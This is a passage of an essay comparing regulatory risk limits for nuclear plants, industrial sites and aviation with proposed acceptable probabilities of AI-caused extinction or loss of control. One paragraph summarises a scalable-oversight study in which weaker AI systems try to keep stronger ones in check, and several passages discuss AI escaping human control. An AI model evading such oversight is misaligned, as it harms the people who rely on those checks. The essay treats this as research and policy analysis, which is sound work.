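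The NRC uses the core-damage and release figures to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. American operators don't have to demonstrate that they meet these figures. Their legal duty is to provide "adequate protection", which has no numerical definition. In 1990 the commissioners said that calculations of reactor risk were too uncertain for such objectives to serve as "licensing standards or requirements". Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of industries written for AI policymakers, wrongly describes the figures as levels that operators must demonstrate.

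The plants whose risk studies the NRC sampled did better than the health objectives, but their risks were calculated, not observed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a critic of the industry, notes that one Tennessee plant was first estimated to be 13 times as likely to have an accident as its sister plant of the same design, then only twice as likely after some recalculation. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one large core melt, which is still too little experience to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years from one several times higher.

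### Britain: two boundaries and a duty between them

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. It wrote the document for the general public, although many experts thought that ordinary people couldn't grasp risk figures or that discussing them would only provoke objections. The document distinguishes a "tolerable" risk from an "acceptable" one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and expect someone to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

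*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the highest yearly risk of death that anyone should normally have to face at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE regards a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable and usually asks for no further reduction. For comparison, HSE puts the yearly chance of death at about 1 in 100 for someone who spends five hours every weekend climbing rocks alone, 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining, 1 in 10,000 from traffic, 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million from lightning.

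The limit for the public therefore matched the risk of dying in traffic. British road deaths have since fallen from more than 5,000 a year to about 1,600, or roughly 1 in 40,000 people, but the limit is still 1 in 10,000.

Between the two boundaries, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or **ALARP**. This means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Suppose a factory imposes a risk of death of 1 in 50,000 per year on each of 1,000 neighbours. A new valve would halve the risk, preventing 0.2 expected deaths over 20 years. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. A £600,000 valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the factory would probably still have to buy it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The factory would not have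 to buy the valve if it cost £40 million.

ALARP is the legal duty, and the numerical boundaries are the regulator's guidelines for applying it. Even when the risk is down to 1 in a million, the duty still applies if a cheap improvement is available. This partly answers the worry about the town council's engineer, who could stop reducing the risk once it met the limit of 1 in 1,000.

HSE explains the scheme as a mixture of three principles. The upper limit reflects equity, since everyone has a right to some protection, whatever the benefits to others. Below that limit, decisions depend mainly on weighing costs against benefits. Good current technology also sets a standard at every level of risk, but not an absolute one, because an absolute standard might require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

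Governments don't always base safety rules on death rates alone. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though deaths had been rare. The public consultation had shown that people expected a very high standard of care from anyone taking children canoeing.

Death rates in Britain are usually far below the limits. In 1999/2000, 1 in 21,438 construction workers and 1 in 12,984 workers in farming, forestry and related trades died at work, against the limit of 1 in 1,000. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public per year in the late 1990s. These are averages, but the limits are meant to protect the most exposed people, such as tenants whose landlord has skipped the safety check on the heating. Still, the gap suggests that the upper limit seldom forces anyone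 to act, and that most of the reduction in risk comes from ALARP and ordinary good practice.

### Do accident statistics show what people accept?

The engineer Chauncey Starr greatly influenced comparisons with everyday risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so he could infer that balance from accident statistics. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough measure of each activity's benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power, that have similar benefits.

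Starr later applied this reasoning to reactors. According to the NRC, in 1981 he proposed an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 deaths per person per year, equal to the risks of routine living, and a design target of about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. His upper limit was 200 times looser than the NRC's later objective for prompt deaths. Both were based on everyday risks, but the NRC set its objective at a thousandth of those risks, while Starr set his limit equal to them.

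The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues doubted that people accept a risk just because they live with it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they asked 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, most of which the participants thought should be safer. Starr's statistics could not have shown this, since people may live with a danger they don't know about or can't afford to avoid.

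In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and colleagues examined three ways of setting limits: relying on professional judgement, comparing new risks with existing ones, and using formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis. They concluded that all three depend on value judgements. The regulators' documents support this conclusion, since someone had to choose 0.1% rather than 1%, coal rather than lightning as the comparison, and a price for preventing a death. The Atomic Industrial Forum wanted to spend up to $100 to avoid each unit of radiation dose, which it equated to $1 million per life saved. The NRC's 1983 trial policy used $1,000, or about $10 million per life on the same conversion.

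The comparisons are still useful, because a resident who learns that a limit equals the risk from traffic can object to it far more easily than one who sees only "10⁻⁴". HSE itself held that the people who bear the risk should make the final judgement, with advice from experts.

### The Netherlands: a limit that tightens with the death toll

Dutch rules for chemical plants and similar sites limit the risk of death for a person who stays in one place near the site to 1 in a million per year. Officials started from the death rate of the safest age group, children of about 10 to 14, which was roughly 1 in 10,000 per year, and allowed industry to add 1% to it. The limit is legally binding for homes, schools and hospitals.

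A second limit covers accidents that kill many people. It takes the form of an **F-N curve**, a graph with the number of deaths, N, along the bottom and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, F, up the side. The Dutch limit is

F ≤ 10⁻³ ÷ N² per year

Accidents that kill ten or more people may happen at most once in 100,000 years at a given site. For 100 deaths the limit is once in 10 million years, and for 1,000 deaths it is once in a billion years. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold.

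Suppose a plant could have two accidents. One would kill 20 people and has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year. The other would kill 200 and has a 1 in 10 million chance. Each adds 0.00002 expected deaths per year. But the annual chance of at least 20 deaths is 1.1 in a million, below the limit of 2.5 in a million, while the chance of at least 200 deaths is four times its limit. The plant would have to reduce the risk of the larger accident first.

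The square reflects a particular dislike of large disasters, and accident statistics don't require it. The NRC's advisory committee also wanted to give large accidents extra weight, but it suggested raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as about 4,000 deaths, compared with a million if the number were squared.

The Dutch F-N limit is a reference value, so a council may permit a site that exceeds it if the council explains why. The current rules still count only accidents that kill at least ten people (Uijt de Haag, 2026, *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL*). In May 2000, a fireworks depot in Enschede exploded and killed 23 people. The depot held more and heavier fireworks than its permit allowed, so a risk calculation that assumes compliance would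 have missed the danger. One disaster can't show that a limit of once in 100,000 years per site has failed, since the country has many sites.

In 2001, Britain's HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site be considered intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The Dutch limit for 50 deaths is 1 in 2.5 million per year, which is 500 times stricter. The practical difference is probably smaller, because a British operator below the limit must still reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and a Dutch council may allow risks above the reference value.

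Cost-benefit analysis influenced Dutch flood defences. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the mathematician David van Dantzig weighed the cost of higher dikes against the losses they would prevent. For the most populous stretch of coast, the government then adopted a standard based on a water level expected once in 10,000 years. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a teaching text, lists this kind of economic optimisation as a third criterion alongside limits on individual and societal risk.

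### The limits side by side

These limits have different units, so the smallest number isn't necessarily the strictest limit.

| Limit | Level and unit | Main origin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: one catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 1960s accident rate, divided among failures; later copied | Design target, used to meet a legal duty |
| US nuclear: prompt death within 1 mile | 0.1% of other accident risk (about 5 in 10 million per person per year) | Everyday risks | Aspiration |
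| US nuclear: fatal cancer within 10 miles | 0.1% of other cancer risk (about 2 in a million per person per year) | Everyday risks | Aspiration |
| US nuclear: core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Judgement about how often the country could bear an accident | Benchmark for regulations |
| US nuclear: large release | 1 in a million per reactor-year | Judgement | Guideline without an agreed definition |
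| UK: upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per person per year | Everyday risks | Guideline |
| UK: broadly acceptable | 1 in a million per person per year | Everyday risks | Guideline; ALARP is the legal duty |
| Netherlands: individual risk | 1 in a million per year at a fixed place | 1% of the lowest death rate by age | Legal limit |
| Netherlands: N or more deaths | 10⁻³ ÷ N² per site per year | Chosen aversion to large accidents | Reference value |

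National regulators set different risk limits for nuclear reactors, even when they measure risk in the same unit. Behrens and Özcan report that France's limit for core damage is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times stricter than the American benchmark.

Koessler and colleagues cite several surveys, including one by Ehrhart and colleagues (2020), as evidence that limits vary across industries and countries. For large accidents, limits can differ by far more than a factor of ten, as the British and Dutch figures for 50 deaths do. The difference depends largely on how steeply each regulator tightens the limit as deaths increase. Suppose two regulators both allow an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, but one tightens the limit in proportion to the number of deaths and the other in proportion to its square. For 1,000 deaths, the first allows an accident once in 10 million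 years and the second once in a billion. The gap would widen further if anyone extended these rules to human extinction.

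## What probability of AI catastrophe has been proposed as acceptable?

The best-known figure comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who would accept a chance of human extinction from AI of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. Most other proposals either call for developers to calculate the risk but set no maximum, or limit what an AI system can do. Physicists faced a similar question earlier about the atomic bomb, and then about particle colliders.

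### Three in a million

In July 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues in Berkeley that the heat of an atomic explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air or the oceans and destroy all life. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, travelled to Michigan to warn Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the bomb project. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton wrote, without giving a probability, that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending humanity. He also wrote that nobody should build the bomb without firmly concluding that it couldn't ignite the air or the sea.

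The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her paraphrase, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had exceeded about three in a million, and the figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem in 1942, rejected this story in 1976. He said the physicists had found that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, so there was no small probability to accept. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues argued in a technical report that the burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could replace it. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and there was little experimental evidence.

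Compton may therefore never have set the limit attributed to him. If he did, it applied once, to the whole project. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. *The Guardian*'s report gave Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Buck's article. According to Improve the News' *AI Firms Urged to Assess Risks to Prevent Loss of Control*, the case for the calculation is that politicians will impose safety standards only once companies have put a percentage on the danger.

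The Compton constant is a risk estimate, and Tegmark did not say how low it would have to be before a company could go ahead. His own estimate, above 90%, would fail any limit that anyone has suggested. He and three students at MIT had studied part of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which weaker AI systems tried to keep stronger ones in check in four simple games. They measured strength on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about ten points out of eleven. At that gap, the weaker system succeeded in 52% of debates but in less than 14% of attempts at each of the other games. These results suggest that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, but using them to estimate the probability of losing control of the world would require many more assumptions.

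### The collider bounds

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, two groups of physicists examined whether it could produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched, and eventually the whole earth, into more of itself. They had theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also calculated harm bounds from astronomy. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the moon still exists and stars don't explode more often than expected. One group's main bound on the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 50 million, while the other group's most conservative bound was about 1 in 100,000.

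Both groups initially presented such bounds as reassuring enough by themselves. The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). He multiplied each bound by the 6 billion people then alive. A chance of 1 in 100,000 comes to 60,000 expected deaths. A chance of 1 in 50 million comes to 120, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill that many people.

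Kent then calculated that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation, the chance of a catastrophe should be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. Over ten years of running, the collider could then impose a total risk of 10⁻¹⁴, two million times lower than the 1 in 50 million bound. He thought there was a respectable case for a far stricter limit if future lives do count.

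Kent objected that the physicists had called their risk bound comfortable without first working out how low it needed to be. His calculation doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, because a bound of 1 in 50 million may only mean that evidence from the moon and stars can't rule out smaller probabilities.

### Russell's figures

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, compares the risk of extinction with that of a nuclear meltdown. He told Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that if the acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, the acceptable chance of extinction "has got to be" between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

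He has stated the looser of these figures several times, for different events and with different justifications. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), he asks for proof that the eight AI companies it grades can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk of extinction should be no worse than the background risk from "asteroids and so on", and that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. At a conference in Munich, he began with a meltdown risk of 1 in a million, ten times higher than in the interview with Whitworth, but arrived at the same 1 in 100 million for extinction, according to Koch in *Germansplaining*.

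A loss of control might not lead to extinction, so the index's limit of 1 in 100 million on losing control is stricter than the same limit on extinction would be. If half of all losses of control led to extinction, the limit would allow a 1 in 200 million chance of extinction. Russell may see little difference between the two events, since he writes in the index that after a loss of control "humanity's survival is no longer in our hands".

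His starting point, a limit of 1 in 10 million, is 1,000 times stricter than the official American benchmark for reactor core damage and 100 times stricter than the French limit. The 1 in a million he used in Munich matches the American guideline for a large release of radioactive material. Some manufacturers calculate very low risks for new reactor designs. Westinghouse estimates a core damage risk of about 5 in 10 million per year for its AP1000, but regulators don't require a risk that low.

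The actual record of nuclear reactors is worse than any of these figures. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had five large core meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Many people don't find that record acceptable, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Still, countries that kept their reactors have lived with a risk far higher than 1 in 10 million.

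It also matters whether Russell's figure applies to one reactor or to all of them. With about 440 reactors in operation, a risk of 1 in 10 million a year for each adds up to about one meltdown somewhere in the world every 23,000 years. A limit on extinction risk has to cover all AI systems together, because extinction can only happen to the whole world.

### From a meltdown to extinction

In the second step of his argument, Russell divides the acceptable probability of a meltdown, 1 in 10 million, by 10 or 100 to get 1 in 100 million or 1 in a billion for extinction, presumably because extinction is so much worse. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, or two million times as many.

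Russell's two limits allow 200,000 times as many expected deaths from extinction as from a meltdown. A meltdown that kills 4,000 people and has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each year adds 0.0004 expected deaths per year. Extinction, which would kill 8 billion people, adds 80 expected deaths per year if its annual chance is 1 in 100 million, and 8 if its annual chance is 1 in a billion.

The figure of 80 deaths a year is an average over many years with no deaths and one year in which everyone dies. It is still useful for comparing policies, and advocates of AI safety research use the same arithmetic. The mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The average counts only people alive today, but Benthall (2026) points out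 in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the potential loss includes everyone who would otherwise have lived before the sun burns out.

Russell's limits of one meltdown in 10 million years and one extinction in 100 million years leave little room for limits on harms in between. According to NDTV, he has called on governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". The scenarios he described to Whitworth included cyberattacks and a small engineered pandemic that could kill thousands or millions. Under his two limits, the limit for a pandemic that kills a million people has to lie between those for a meltdown and extinction.

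The comparison with asteroids supports the looser figure better, and it doesn't depend on reactors. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) at about 1 in a million per century, which is 1 in 100 million per year. But his estimate for supervolcanoes is 100 times higher, so someone who chose them as the benchmark could defend a limit of 1 in a million per year by the same reasoning.

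People also do not choose to face the risk from asteroids, but they can decide whether to build an AI system. Adding an AI risk of the same size would double the total. American nuclear regulators limited the risk from reactors to a thousandth of comparable everyday risks, and a thousandth of the asteroid risk would be 1 in 100 billion per year.

### Extending the Dutch curve to everyone

Dutch officials tighten their societal limit as accidents get larger, and the formula still produces an answer if N is the population of the world:

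10⁻³ ÷ (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year

At that rate, humanity could expect to go extinct once in more than four trillion times the age of the universe.

The square in the formula has an enormous effect. On a graph where both axes go up in powers of ten, it makes the Dutch limit a straight line with a slope of −2. A line with a slope of −1 would tighten only in proportion to the death toll. If that line also allows an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, its limit for extinction is

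10⁻⁵ × 10 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year

The two lines agree exactly at ten deaths, but their limits for extinction differ by a factor of 800 million. Here they are beside the other candidates:

| Basis for the limit | Chance of extinction per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch limit on individual risk | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| Russell, looser figure | 10⁻⁸ | 80 |
| Russell, stricter figure | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |
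| A thousandth of the asteroid risk | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08 |
| British figure for 50 deaths, slope −1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Dutch figure for 10 deaths, slope −1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0001 |
| Kent, from radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000008 |
| Dutch figure for 10 deaths, slope −2 | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | About 10⁻¹³ |

The first and last rows come from the same country's rules. If everyone dies together, each person's chance of being killed equals the chance of extinction, so the individual limit would allow a 1 in a million chance of extinction per year. The societal limit is more than 10¹⁶ times stricter. The two limits work reasonably well together in a neighbourhood beside a chemical plant, where one limits the risk to the nearest residents and the other limits the risk of many people dying at once.

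A slope of −1 allows the same number of expected deaths from accidents of every size, so one accident that kills 8 billion people counts the same as 800 million accidents that kill ten each. A slope of −2 treats the single large accident as far worse. The American nuclear regulator's advisers suggested a power of 1.2, which corresponds to a slope of −1.2, between these two. A line with that slope through the Dutch ten-death point reaches about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ at extinction. Changing the slope from −1 to −1.2 barely affects the limit for an accident with 20 deaths, but it makes the limit for extinction about 60 times stricter.

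Russell's figures imply a much gentler slope. A line from the Dutch ten-death point to 1 in 100 million at 8 billion deaths has a slope of about −0.34, and a line to 1 in a billion has a slope of about −0.45. Either line would allow larger accidents to cause more expected deaths than smaller ones, which is the opposite of the aversion to large accidents that Dutch officials built into their rule. Russell doesn't present his figures as points on an F-N curve, so he isn't being inconsistent. But anyone defending them by analogy with industrial safety has to explain why the limit should tighten so slowly as the death toll rises.

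A different problem with the stricter limits is that no activity can be shown to meet them, so they don't help officials tell dangerous activities from harmless ones. For example, nobody could show that opening a bakery has less than a 10⁻²³ chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in human extinction.

Regulators chose their slopes for accidents that kill tens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. Extending the lines to 8 billion deaths goes millions of times beyond that range, and we can't determine from the regulators' data which slope to keep. The extrapolation is still useful for exposing how much extra weight a proposed limit gives to the size of the disaster, from little at 10⁻⁸ to a great deal at 10⁻²³.

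### Proposals without a probability

Behrens and Özcan, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, offer AI policymakers a procedure drawn from the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, in which someone tests for a fully defined condition, rates the resulting risk and takes a fully defined action to reduce it. They found that AI companies had instead defined both the conditions and the actions loosely. Their comparison also includes Danish regulators, who judge a medicine by the ratio of its benefits to its risks, so the tolerable risk, unlike that for reactors and aircraft, depends on what the medicine can do for the patient.

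At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their AI would be "intolerable". To help them, a group at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity held workshops, in which Russell took part, and published its advice in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) cover eight kinds of risk, from biological weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination, but say they "do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes".

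Much of their advice concerns capability thresholds. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, they suggest a limit well below the ability of a human expert, perhaps halfway. More generally, they would act when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, which they define as anything greater than detectable. This leaves a margin before the increase becomes severe. They also warn against using existing models as the only baseline for a new open-weight model.

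Like Koessler and colleagues, they favour capability thresholds largely because risk estimates are so uncertain. But a threshold such as "halfway to an expert" doesn't correspond to any particular chance of mass death.

Developers who use these thresholds must choose whether to compare them with an estimate or an upper bound. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 12, and the threshold is 10. The estimate is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. In that case, Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial to narrow the interval.

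The Future of Life Institute's index advises Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to replace loosely defined criteria with "quantitative risk-tied thresholds", but the advice doesn't include a value.

### The odds that AI developers give

Leaders of AI companies have been more willing to estimate the probability of a catastrophe than to say what probability would be acceptable. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems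 despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high".

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term but didn't give a number, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

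Similar figures had been public for years before these warnings caused alarm. In a BBC interview in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within the next three decades. Musk has given figures as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Whitworth also attributes a figure of 10% to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell says that different company leaders put the chance of extinction at 10%, 20%, 25% or even 50%.

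To compare these figures with an annual limit, we have to spread each one over a period. Where reports give no period, the table uses both a decade and a century:

| Person | Stated chance | Outcome | Period | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | 10 years | Over 1 in 95 |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Extinction | 30 years | 1 in 285 to 1 in 135 |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported | At least 1 in 95 (decade) or 1 in 950 (century) |
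| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 1 in 35 (decade) or 1 in 350 (century) |

Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times Russell's looser limit and ten million times the stricter one. If Amodei's 25% applies to a single decade, the annual risk equals the rate at which American bridges of the 1870s collapsed each year, though those collapses did not put all of humanity at risk.

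Russell's own comparisons are less careful about units. In Munich he said that the risk was 10 million times too high, which is 1 in 10 divided by 1 in 100 million. But the 1 in 100 million is a risk per year, and the 1 in 10 usually isn't. He told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which would be about right for a 10% chance spread over a century.

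Spreading the risk evenly over the years may be misleading, because many of the people who give these estimates fear one transition, when AI systems become too capable for anyone to control. If people get through it safely, the later risk could be much lower. A single limit for the whole transition might then make more sense than an annual one. Buck's version of Compton's rule, which set the limit at three in a million, offers a precedent. A 10% chance of catastrophe is about 33,000 times that limit, and neither figure has to be converted to an annual rate for the comparison.

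These estimates don't necessarily show how much risk the speakers find acceptable. Nanda's "ridiculously high" is plainly not an endorsement. Gardels reports that Russell thinks company leaders face a prisoner's dilemma, in which any company that stopped on its own would lose its investors and be overtaken. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they would stop if everyone else did. An executive could believe that the total risk is 10% and that her own company slightly reduces it. Her company might then tolerate little added risk from its own work, even though it continues that work in a world she considers extremely dangerous.

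Others reject the estimates. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fears people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than AI itself. Benthall objects that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", another researcher's phrase from the dispute, is too vague to have a probability because it's unclear what would be similarly bad. He also finds "AI" too imprecise to name a hazard. Axios adds that, inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

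These objections apply much more to the estimates than to the limits. Dividing Hubinger's estimate by a thousand still leaves a chance of about 1 in 95,000 per year, roughly a thousand times Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million. An extinction risk from AI of 1 in a billion per year would meet both of Russell's limits, but it would still be about 800 times too high for the line through the British figure and 80,000 times too high for the gentler of the two Dutch lines.

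## By what standard should the limit be chosen?

The candidate limits on extinction differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, and no one can choose among them by arithmetic alone. People who defend a limit usually appeal to consistency with other industries, a comparison of costs and benefits, the consent of those at risk, or precaution. Koessler and colleagues note that any such choice may reflect an ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit. They think numerical limits draw most strongly on the principle of utility, which judges an action by its total harms and benefits, though whoever sets the limits can also build in fairness and rights.

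### Equal limits for equal risks

The argument from consistency holds that a death is equally bad whether a reactor, an aircraft or an AI system causes it. Regulators already limit the risk of death from reactors and aircraft, so unless AI differs in some important way, its developers should meet limits at least as strict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, uses this argument against anyone who would accept a 10% chance of extinction. It points out that governments routinely demand strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

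That is a strong objection to 10%, but it helps less in choosing between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, because the industries' limits differ. For example, an AI developer that met the British limit for large accidents could still far exceed the Dutch one.

Consistency can also mean spending safety money where it prevents the most deaths, which may leave different technologies with unequal risks. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds help society allocate its safety resources consistently. Suppose another $10 million spent on reactor safety would prevent one death, while the same money spent on AI safety would prevent five. Moving the money to AI would save four more lives, even if AI were already the less dangerous of the two. If AI were instead very expensive to make safer, the same reasoning would leave it with a higher risk than reactors.

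The most serious objection is that no other industry is comparable to AI. Its larger benefits are a reason for a looser limit, since advanced AI might cure most diseases, whereas a reactor produces electricity, which other power stations can also produce. But the disaster could also be worse, which is a reason for a stricter limit. People survive a meltdown and can close the other reactors, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no survivors.

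A defender of consistency can reply that the industrial limits are only a starting point. A worse potential disaster can only justify tighter limits, and larger benefits should loosen them only if nobody can get those benefits more safely. I think this reply is mostly right, but it means we can't just copy an industrial limit.

A heart patient may accept a risk of dying in surgery that no airline could impose on its passengers, because the disease would otherwise kill him and he is the one who benefits. To decide whether the risk limit for AI should be more like that for a nuclear reactor or that for an operation, we have to ask how large the benefits are and who receives them.

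### Ten million dollars a life

Cost-benefit analysis assumes that an activity should go ahead if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, whoever receives them, and that analysts can express both in the same unit, usually money. American agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million, a figure known as the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of a particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

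The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI. As Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

which is more than America's yearly output per person, about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

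We can also start from the benefit and calculate the limit. If AI is worth $240 a year to someone, the price of a $20 monthly subscription, the benefit outweighs any yearly risk of death below $240 ÷ $10 million, or about 1 in 42,000. Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million corresponds to a benefit of ten cents a year. So a person who counts only people alive today and values AI at more than ten cents a year can't defend Russell's limit on these grounds alone.

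Even once the risk is down to 1 in 42,000, developers should halve it again if doing so costs less than $120 a year per person, because that is what the further reduction would be worth to each person.

The $10 million figure comes from small risks, and it becomes less believable as the risk grows. Taken literally, it implies that people would sell their lives for $10 million. Jones therefore also builds models in which extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, while staying alive keeps its value.

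Jones calculates how much a society should spend to reduce a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade, assuming that half of the risk is removable and that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. If only people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year. But if the initial risk is 0.1%, the best policy is to spend nothing. A risk of 0.1% per decade is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 10,000 times Russell's looser limit.

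### Growth against extinction

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how much risk is worth taking for economic growth. In the first model, society must decide when to switch off an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

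δ × *v* ≤ *g*

In America a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. With *g* at 10% and δ at 1%, society should keep the AI running until *v* reaches 10. *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

How fast *v* rises depends on γ, the degree of risk aversion. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Consumption must then grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10, so the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. If γ is 3, the accumulated risk is 2%.

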